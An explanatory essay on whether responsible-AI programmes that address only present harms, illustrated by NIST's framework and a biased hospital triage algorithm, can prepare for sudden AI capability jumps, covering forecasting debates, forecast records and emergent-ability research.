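# Can present-focused harm mitigation prepare organizations for AI capability jumps they refuse to forecast?

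## What are present-focused harm mitigation and capability jumps?

Present-focused harm mitigation is one form of responsible-AI practice, which is an organization's routines for finding, measuring and reducing harms from the AI it builds or uses. The people in charge set priorities based on harms already observed or clearly under way, such as a face-recognition system that makes more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones. They decline to predict what AI will be able to do next.

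A capability jump is a larger gain in AI's abilities than the recent trend would produce over the same period. Jumps are awkward for a present-focused programme because a new ability has no record of harm, which the programme uses to decide what to work on.

### The responsible-AI cycle

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a convenient model of present-focused harm mitigation. NIST released the voluntary framework on January 26, 2023, and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and the list of systems in use. "Map" covers working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring. "Manage" covers what the organization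 does about the results, up to switching the system off. NIST says organizations may take the functions in almost any order and should keep returning to them, rather than treat them as a checklist.

According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and the revision of the text is still in progress. NIST has also begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as on its *Super intelligence* page, so in its 2026 documents the phrase means AI.

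For example, many US health systems buy software that ranks patients by expected need, so that the sickest get scarce extra care first. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

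The cycle starts with an inventory, which NIST places under its govern function. The hospital needs a list of the AI systems it runs and someone with the time to keep it current. The list should include the triage tool, even though an outside company made it, and systems that staff may not think of as clinical AI. A hospital that lists only its predictive tools will miss generative AI, which is the more common kind according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, an October 2026 analysis of a national survey.

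The next step, impact assessment, is the central part of map. The hospital writes down how likely each possible impact is and how bad it would be. NIST says to base these estimates on the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. For a triage tool, the relevant history includes triage by people. Black and Hispanic patients in emergency departments frequently get lower urgency scores than White patients, which can mean longer waits and worse outcomes, as Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023) note in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*. An assessor who knows this has a reason to look for the same pattern in the software before it scores any patients. The assessor should also ask what the software predicts. In this case it predicted next year's medical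 costs, which the manufacturer used as a stand-in for medical need.

Testing is part of NIST's "measure" function, and NIST lists fairness and bias among the things to test. The result can depend on which test is used. The tool looked fair as a predictor of costs, since Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues counted 4.8 chronic conditions per Black patient and 3.8 per White patient. The software had no access to race. The gap arose because the software predicted costs, and Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients.

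Of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, only 61% check accuracy on their own patients and 44% check for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a May 2026 article on evaluating medical AI. Rich health systems run these checks more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas.

Someone then decides whether to release the system. NIST calls this a "go/no-go decision", and a "go" usually comes with conditions. At the hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were put forward for the extra-care programme automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor considered the score and other information when deciding whether to enrol them. Human review like this is a common safeguard, but the researchers found that it corrected very little here. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the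 same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic illness at the same scores would have given 26.9%.

Monitoring, also part of measure, means watching the system in ordinary use. Hundreds of US hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that a later check on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had not recognized how poor it was because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge performance across a population.

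Incident reports are supposed to inform people who can act on a problem. NIST places this reporting under its "manage" function and wants organizations to tell affected communities as well. But reporting can miss harms like those of the triage tool, because a patient whom nobody calls has no event to report. Outside researchers with unusual access to the data found that problem. It may also be unclear who has to act. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as remaining work.

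Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if the software had treated equally sick patients equally, the Black share of patients it automatically put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that they then worked together to replace the cost target with one that combined cost and health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

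A fixed system goes back to the start of the cycle, and some hospitals now run the whole cycle themselves. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how UC Davis Health checked its own tool on 114,311 patients. The tool under-predicted hospital use for some groups, including people in the least healthy neighbourhoods. Staff changed how they collected data and tried phoning patients at different times of the month, and an oversight committee now receives reports on the model's performance. The checks needed only a part-time statistician, but building and introducing the procedure took a team two years. The response lag is the time between a capability appearing and a working safeguard against its harms, and for hospital risk scores it has been years. That is tolerable if what the tool does changes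 little in that time.

### Harm and risk

A harm is damage that has already happened, while a risk is damage that may happen, with a size and a likelihood. The Black patients who missed out on extra care in 2014 suffered a harm. The possibility that the next version of the software will overlook patients who speak little English is a risk.

In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) criticize industry and academia for confusing risks with harms. For example, a Microsoft classification lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something goes wrong. They think this confusion is convenient for companies, which can talk about speculative dangers and leave present damage alone. Their own definition of risks as negative impacts that *will* occur is a little off, since a risk may never come true. They want organizations to put present harms first,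 but also to prepare for later risks.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences, so anyone who fills in an impact assessment honestly is making a statement about the future. A present-focused programme differs from others in that it estimates likelihood only from past uses and incident reports, and it has nothing to enter for events they don't cover. NIST also tells organizations to track "emergent" risks, to have procedures for recovering from a previously unknown risk once they identify it, and to halt development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present. A hospital can follow the framework by concentrating on its incident log or by looking ahead to future risks.

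### Three things people call forecasting

Whether a programme "refuses to forecast" depends on what the word covers, and people use it for three activities.

A forecast commits the speaker to the most when it predicts a date, such as "by the end of 2028, an AI assistant will assess emergency patients as well as our senior nurses do." Giving a probability commits the speaker to less, such as "there is a 30% chance of that within two years." Both are forecasts in the strict sense, claims about what will happen. A hospital makes an implicit forecast if it signs a five-year contract for triage software and sets aside no money to reassess it. It is betting that little will change in five years, whatever its managers think of forecasting.

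Exploring a scenario is different from forecasting. The hospital's planners suppose that, after an overnight update, the assistant on the ward computers can assess patients convincingly and tired staff have started to rely on it. They then ask who would notice, who has the authority to turn it off, and how the ward would run that night without it. They can do this without saying that it will happen or how likely it is, just as a hospital can rehearse for a train crash without predicting one. So an organization can object to naming a date and still plan by working through scenarios.

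In practice, preparing for scenarios can blur into forecasting them. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft, put out for comment in October 2026, that would have organizations quantify "risk scenarios" in financial and other terms so that executives can divide money among competing risks. Once scenarios compete for a budget, somebody will want to know which is more likely. Even choosing which one to rehearse depends on some sense of what is plausible.

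### Three ways a capability can arrive suddenly

A capability can surprise an organization in three ways, but only a gain above trend is strictly a capability jump.

A gain above trend can be measured in months. Suppose the best score on some test has risen by one point a month, and a model that comes out a month after the last record-holder scores eight points higher. That model made eight months of ordinary progress in one month, so it is seven months ahead of trend. The figure depends on the trend line. If scores had lately been rising by two points a month, the same model would be only three months ahead. Such a jump also surprises people who forecast by extending the trend line.

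A gradual improvement in accuracy can take an AI system past the threshold where it becomes useful. Suppose an AI agent arranges a patient's referral in twenty steps, from reading the chart to booking the appointment, and that any wrong step ruins the referral and errors are independent. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the agent completes about 12% of referrals (0.9 to the 20th power). At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99%, 82%. A nine-point gain in accuracy per step has turned a useless agent into one a busy clinic would adopt within weeks. Someone who tracked the accuracy and knew roughly where the threshold lay could have predicted this, but staff who gave up on the agent after trying it once at 90% would not have.

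A capability gain can also go unnoticed. For example, a vendor replaces the model inside a note-taking assistant with one that can interpret test results and suggest whom to see first. The hospital's inventory still lists the product as a note-taker. Nurses find out what it can do before the responsible-AI team does, and the hospital acquires a second triage tool without an impact assessment. This surprise isn't evidence about the pace of AI, because the hospital could have found the ability by testing for it, without a forecast. The sepsis model is evidence that hospitals can go a long time without knowing what their own software does, although in that case the surprise was that an ability was missing.

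Around the time the European Union adopted its AI Act, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether organizations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% of the panel disagreed that they were, and many of them gave the pace of the technology as a reason. The poll measured opinion and did not separate organizations that forecast from those that refuse to.

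Some organizations take their agenda from known harms and decline to predict what AI will do next. Such an organization can cope with a capability that arrives faster than it expected only if some part of its ordinary cycle also works against harms that nobody has yet seen. Otherwise, it needs forecasts or something else that serves the same purpose.

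## Why do some people refuse to forecast AI capabilities?

Many organizations have no AI forecast because nobody there thought to make one. Many US hospitals do not even check their predictive models on their own patients, and probably few of those hospitals have a view on the limits of prediction. A smaller number of researchers and critics choose not to forecast. If their reasons are good, a present-focused programme loses little by attending only to harms that are already visible.

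### People who decline on purpose

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models, whose co-authors objected in a joint statement through the DAIR Institute, a research organization founded by one of them, Timnit Gebru. They wanted attention on what companies were doing to people now, not on imagined future systems. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Ignoring active harms, she said, was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her objection is about who sets the agenda, so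 it would apply even if AI capabilities were easy to predict.

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to being told the future is settled. Technologists keep announcing that AI will bring either doom or abundance and that nobody has a choice. Watters (2026) replies, "They're wrong. We do," in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor refuse a narrower set of forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they decline to put probabilities on AI catastrophes or to base policy on other people's estimates. But they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, and they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They call this picture the median outcome but attach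 no probabilities to it. They do not forecast past a certain stage, arguing that someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but would have wasted their time trying to predict computers.

Even the people best known for refusing to forecast AI capabilities make forecasts in the strict sense. They also want people to do something else instead, which makes them fairly easy to distinguish from an organization that has never considered whether to forecast.

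### Whether forecasts help to sell AI

Anyone who studies the effects of powerful future AI has to assume that AI is powerful and becoming more so. Companies that sell AI want everyone to assume this too, so such work may make their marketing more credible. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), a defence of looking ahead, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that ethicists of technology made a similar complaint in the 2000s about attempts to anticipate the ethics of nanotechnology. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks promoters use hype about timing to manipulate capital markets.

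Lazar replies that a conditional claim cannot add to the hype, because describing what would happen if AI agents could run a clinic's bookings does not predict that they will. He adds that calling a claim hype does not refute it, and that an accurate description of AI may sound like an advertisement. His point about conditionals seems a little hasty, since a hospital manager who reads ten reports on what would happen if AI replaced junior doctors will probably conclude that it is about to replace them.

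People who distrust vendors have a good reason to record dated predictions and check them, as Brooks does, rather than refuse to forecast. He published his predictions on January 1, 2018, and reviews them every January. A dated prediction can embarrass the person who made it, so it is much less useful to a salesman than a vague promise.

### Whether forecasts take attention from people harmed now

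Mitchell's complaint implies that time spent on future systems takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. Lazar calls this "wrong on every level". In his view, campaigners win attention through political skill, and whether one cause helps or hurts another is an empirical question. Future harms might also be worse than present ones, and nobody can find out without studying them.

That may be right about public debate, but it is less convincing inside an organization. UC Davis Health's team needed two years to build and introduce its checks for a single risk score, and a hospital with three people working on responsible AI cannot spend the same hour on two problems. The objection therefore applies most strongly to foresight work that takes a lot of staff time, and hardly at all to an afternoon spent working out who could switch off a faulty system at night.

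Lazar also argues that looking ahead has already protected people from the harms that present-focused critics care about. Discrimination by machine-learning systems has so far done less damage than the research gave reason to fear. He credits researchers who showed early that careless use would produce predictable bias, and who pressed developers to fix or abandon such systems. This is hard to check, since nobody can observe what would have happened without them. And the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which picked patients for extra care, was already in use when they found its bias. Lazar himself says the researchers acted beforehand "or at least early", and a present-focused programme can also act early.

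### Whether forecasts treat technology as fate

Technological determinism is the belief that a technology's effects follow from the technology itself, whatever people do with it. It has produced some bad predictions. Lazar lists the fears that AI-written text would destroy democratic institutions by itself and that social media would trap everyone in echo chambers. He also lists the belief that targeted advertising could control people, when research finds that its effects are modest at best. Watters sees determinism even in the phrase "normal technology", because it suggests that technology always moves toward progress.

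Lazar answers that people look ahead to find where they can still change the outcome. What AI will be able to do is also a separate question from how people will use it. A hospital has almost no influence over whether next year's models can read an X-ray, but much more over whether they read its patients' X-rays. A manager who has thought about that beforehand has more choice than one who finds the feature already switched on. Watters is right about use, but declining to predict capabilities does nothing to protect the choice she wants people to have.

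### How far ahead Lazar would look

Lazar thinks looking ahead is most worthwhile when a technology is improving fast, discoveries may reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence them. He has little doubt about the pace or the stakes of AI. He also thinks AI is unusually open to influence because developers can build limits into an AI agent, while an ethicist cannot adjust a new drug's side effects to suit human values.

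People disagree more about how quickly discoveries spread. Narayanan and Kapoor say that organizations take years to adapt their habits to a new tool, even if it is free and available to everyone. Lazar points out that the companies paying for AI research also supply software people already use. Microsoft put new OpenAI models into Copilot, and Amazon put Anthropic's Claude into Alexa. Both sides can be right about different products. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI triage system, but if its staff already rely on a note-taking assistant, a better model reaches them overnight.

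Lazar's method is scenario work in the strict sense, and it avoids predicting how the world will turn out. The analyst takes a capability that today's systems might plausibly develop, assumes society stays roughly as it is, and asks which features of the system would make good or bad outcomes more likely. AI agents, for instance, might stay too unreliable to use for years, match a competent office worker, or outdo people at everything. Without choosing between these possibilities, Lazar asks what each would do to society. One of his answers is that agents released into an economy of a few large platforms would tend to give those platforms more power. He treats this as a hazard for designers to work against and does not predict that it will happen.

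He limits the method to what he calls the technological horizon, the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know of present AI and present institutions. Beyond the horizon, he says, speculation has almost no rules, there is no existing system to adjust, and the best course is usually to wait for evidence. A capability that extends what current models do may lie inside the horizon even if it is ten years away, and one that works in an unfamiliar way may lie outside even if it arrives next month. Because the horizon doesn't depend on timing, the method is well suited to capability jumps. A plan for an AI agent that arranges referrals unaided is the same whether the agent arrives in six months or six years.

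Lazar then asks about transformative AI, by which he means AI that rapidly changes nearly every sector and has abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He suspects that it falls inside the horizon, because he expects it to resemble today's models, come from today's leading companies and arrive in a world with much the same institutions. Someone who doubts those assumptions should conclude that it lies beyond the horizon, and he accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

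Even within the horizon, Lazar would begin cautiously, by looking for gaps in a company's own plans. For example, a company that wants to build a safe superintelligence should be able to explain how voters would keep control of it. A bolder approach could list the assumptions in today's laws and political theories that such AI would make false, such as the assumption that all persons have roughly equal abilities. The boldest approach would be to write a new political theory for that world, which Lazar thinks is riskier but may be necessary. He also wants people to start drafting procedures now, so that they can adapt them at short notice.

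Calling a capability "plausible" still involves some forecasting. Lazar sees a "non-trivial prospect" of transformative AI within a decade, which is a loose forecast. An organization that follows him has to decide which capabilities to take seriously, but it can do so without predicting when they will arrive.

### Prediction or resilience

The objection that forecasts are unreliable is older than AI. David Collingridge, a theorist of technology control, built a method around his distrust of prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability can rest on many similar past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or on an exact model, as in poker, but that neither is available for AI catastrophes. Estimates of their probability are therefore personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

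They also object that capability forecasters, who need questions with clear answers, ask about narrow tests. The forecasting website Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its users put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 95%. AI could pass those exams without being able to do anybody's job, so even a correct forecast could be useless to a hospital.

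They instead recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from a harm whatever its cause. This still requires acting before any harm occurs. Their recommendations include technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of harms, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They expect these measures to be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They are less sure about open models and more competition, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A hospital, for example, might practise running a ward on paper for a night, which would help it prepare for a power cut, a cyberattack or a faulty AI update.

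Kapoor and Narayanan's position has since changed. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they said they were shifting their attention from AI's present-day and near-term effects to the medium term. By May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they stressed that slow adoption slows AI's effect on jobs but does not slow attackers. They thought AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They still preferred resilience to restrictions on models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

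Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) launched a research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement for early warning. People who still cite them as a reason not to think about where AI is going are relying on an outdated account of their views.

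Their argument about probabilities is also stronger for catastrophes than for capabilities. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to count, but researchers have measured AI's abilities for years, so they can check past forecasts against the results.

### The record since early 2025

In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the industry's hype. Eighteen months later, he scored his own forecasts and other people's in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The table shows some of his results. FrontierMath is a test of hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. METR is a research organization that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. Superforecasters are people with the best records at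 predicting geopolitical events.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
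| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | By October 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. This gives the argument about hype some support, because the vendors' dates were too early. But a reader who dismissed those dates altogether and trusted the superforecasters would have been further from the truth. The record is harder to reconcile with Watters's view. In November 2026, weeks after AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, she was still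 saying that people who fear superintelligence vastly exaggerate what AI can do.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On the curve that scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

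Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on economic output or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and several of his measures rise together whenever models improve, so the six misses are weaker evidence than six independent misses would be. And he covers only one 18-month period, in which progress happened to be fast.

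Other forecasters have expected progress too soon. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI went from helpful assistants to superintelligence in under three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of their scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but the best model scored 74.5%. In 1956, the organizers of a conference at Dartmouth hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards human-like AI in two months.

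### How far apart forecasters are

The 2026 forecasts disagree too widely to give a planner much to rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast is about twenty years earlier, even though its test is, if anything, harder.

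Individual forecasters also change their predictions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly shorter timelines, and the November update then shortened them sharply. After the release of GPT-5 in 2025 changed many people's minds about AI's future, Narayanan and Kapoor asked how good anyone's evidence could be if a single product could do that. Their question is fair, although never revising a forecast would be worse.

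Even a panel's median forecast can mislead a planner. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a million-dollar prize. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one ten months later. A 60% chance by 2040 allows for a solution in 2026, so the forecast was not exactly wrong, but nobody reading it would have prepared for one the following autumn. Across all the panel's questions, about half the variation in answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

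### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes an MIT-led Delphi study about harm instead of capability. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see how the group answered, and may then revise their answers. For each of 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks, the 272 participants estimated how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels of severity between 2025 and 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms.

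The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks under two scenarios. If organizations and governments added no new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. If organizations and governments made sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, it was still above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numbers like these, and there are reasons for caution. The team recruited people who work on AI risk, who may worry more than others. A few very high answers can pull up an average. The threshold also groups very different events, since one bad hurricane can do $100 billion in damage while killing far fewer than a million people. The study also didn't estimate when any capability would arrive.

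The order of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages. The experts expected the worst harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. A hospital's incident log would contain a little about false information and hardly anything about the other risks. Comparing the two scenarios also shows where the experts think ordinary effort would not be enough.

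### What errors in one direction mean for planning

Forecasts that err mostly in one direction are easier for planners to use than forecasts that are too high as often as too low. A hospital that knows recent forecasts of AI capabilities were too low can take the experts' date and ask what it would do if the capability arrived in half the time.

An organization that refuses to forecast can still be wrong about AI progress, because planning only for what AI can do today assumes there will be none. METR's measure of task length stood at 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By Todd's account, AI had reached three hours in April, so that prediction looked too cautious almost immediately. But a planner who assumed no change was still using 1.5 hours, which was further from the truth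 than the experts' prediction.

Forecasters can overcorrect for their last error. They have already moved their predicted dates earlier, and those dates will be too early if progress slows. The harm depends on how an organization uses the forecast. A hospital that dismisses its triage nurses because it expects AI to replace them by 2028 will be in serious trouble if the AI arrives late. A hospital that holds a drill, or adds a right to reassess the software to its contract, loses a few days of staff time. The record supports planning for more capability than the forecasts suggest, provided that the plans can be abandoned with little loss.

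Forecasts that differ by twenty years support part of the case for refusing to forecast, because no organization should stake itself on a single date. Building resilience is a sound response, but an organization still has to decide how much it needs. A hospital that prepares to run without its AI systems must decide whether to prepare for one night or one month, and how many wards might lose them at once. Plans based on past incidents will be inadequate if the next systems do much more of the hospital's work.

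## Do AI capabilities jump, and how much warning is there?

An organization that makes no forecasts can still use someone else's trend line, as long as AI capabilities follow the trend. When a capability jumps, it arrives earlier than projected, so the organization needs to know how large such errors tend to be.

### How to measure a jump

Researchers calculate how many months a new model is ahead of trend by fitting a line to the scores of past record-holders and extending it to the new model's release date. They then divide the model's lead over the line by the line's monthly rise.

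Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes such a line for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In November 2026 the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes about 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 × 12).

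Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of trend, not 4.3, because GPT-6 Astra, the model whose record it beat, was itself above the trend line. If the earlier record-holder had been poor for its time, a model could have beaten it easily and still been below trend. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, the line stood at about 167.9. GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 was still about a month ahead of the line, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points above it.

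Even that may be chance. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026 and also gives a range that should contain the next record-holder's score nine times out of ten. For mid-November, that range was 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored just inside the top of it, so someone who had planned for the upper end would have been ready. The range is nearly ten points wide, or about eight months of progress.

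The result also depends on which trend continues. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a 5-point gap would equal ten months. Extending that older trend to November 2026 would have given an expected top score of about 146. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested for a change of slope on four measures, including this index and METR's measure of task length, and found a break in several of them. It was published in April 2026, about a year and a half after the break. Todd's forecasts of early 2025 had the same problem. A planner can see a high score on the day it appears, but a change of slope takes much longer to confirm and eventually makes a bigger difference.

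### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated sudden progress in terms of model size before they debated dates. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly once a model's size or training passes some threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models' answers are no better than chance up to a certain scale and then become much better. Multi-step reasoning was one example. If abilities do emerge like this, testing small models reveals little about what a larger one will do.

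Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an artifact of the metric. Researchers had often marked whole answers right or wrong. Such scores, like the success rate of the twenty-step referral agent, stay low while each step becomes more reliable, then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the probability that models gave to each correct piece of text, performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale.

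*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems that take several steps to solve. Average scores were close to zero for models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and rose sharply above that level. The researchers then scored each step separately, left out the five best models, and fitted a line to the rest. The line predicted the larger models' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last one. In one set of problems, the last step was a simple division, which hardly anyone would call an emergent ability. The researchers suspect that small errors in earlier steps accumulated and made the final answer wrong.

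Later work has not fully supported either side. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a few abilities still appear abruptly on smooth metrics. The researchers trained models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. Performance rose steadily with scale for some random numbers and jumped for others. They concluded that a larger model has a better chance of a breakthrough, but no guarantee of one. Training many full-size models would cost too much, so they used toy models and language models that they had partly reset. The largest systems may behave differently.

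*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a proposal by Du and colleagues to define emergent abilities by a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rather than by its size. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. The review also quotes Lu and colleagues, who think that supposedly emergent abilities come from a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

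*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but improves steadily on a finer one. For a hospital, the pass-or-fail measure is usually the one that matters, because an incomplete referral is no use to a patient. The finer measure can give some warning, but only if someone chose it beforehand and kept recording it. The Korean problems came with a known list of steps to score, but nobody has such a list for most jobs.

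### From test scores to paid work

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a pass-or-fail test that gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". The two models were 4.3 months apart on Epoch AI's general index, but Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects acceptably.

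Todd's warning about misreading test scores applies here too. The rise from 21% to 41.3% is the larger one in percentage points, but such scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is usually straightened by taking the logarithm of successes divided by failures. On that scale, the rise from 2.5% to 21% was more than twice as large as the rise from 21% to 41.3%. Most of the progress happened while the agents were still failing at most jobs. A business that tried an agent in October 2025 and saw it fail 39 times out of 40 would have had little reason to keep checking.

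Three scores are too few to fit a trend line, so they cannot show how many months ahead of trend the 41.3% was.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The evidence for a jump is stronger in hacking. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, which would use it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing.

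An attacker has to find a weakness in some software and then build an exploit, a working method of using the weakness to do something unauthorized. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a cyber version of Epoch's index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

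Someone watching only the general index could have missed this. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Epoch AI lists its score as 162.5, when the trend line was at 162.0. If Mythos Preview had scored the same in April, it would have been only two or three months ahead of the general trend.

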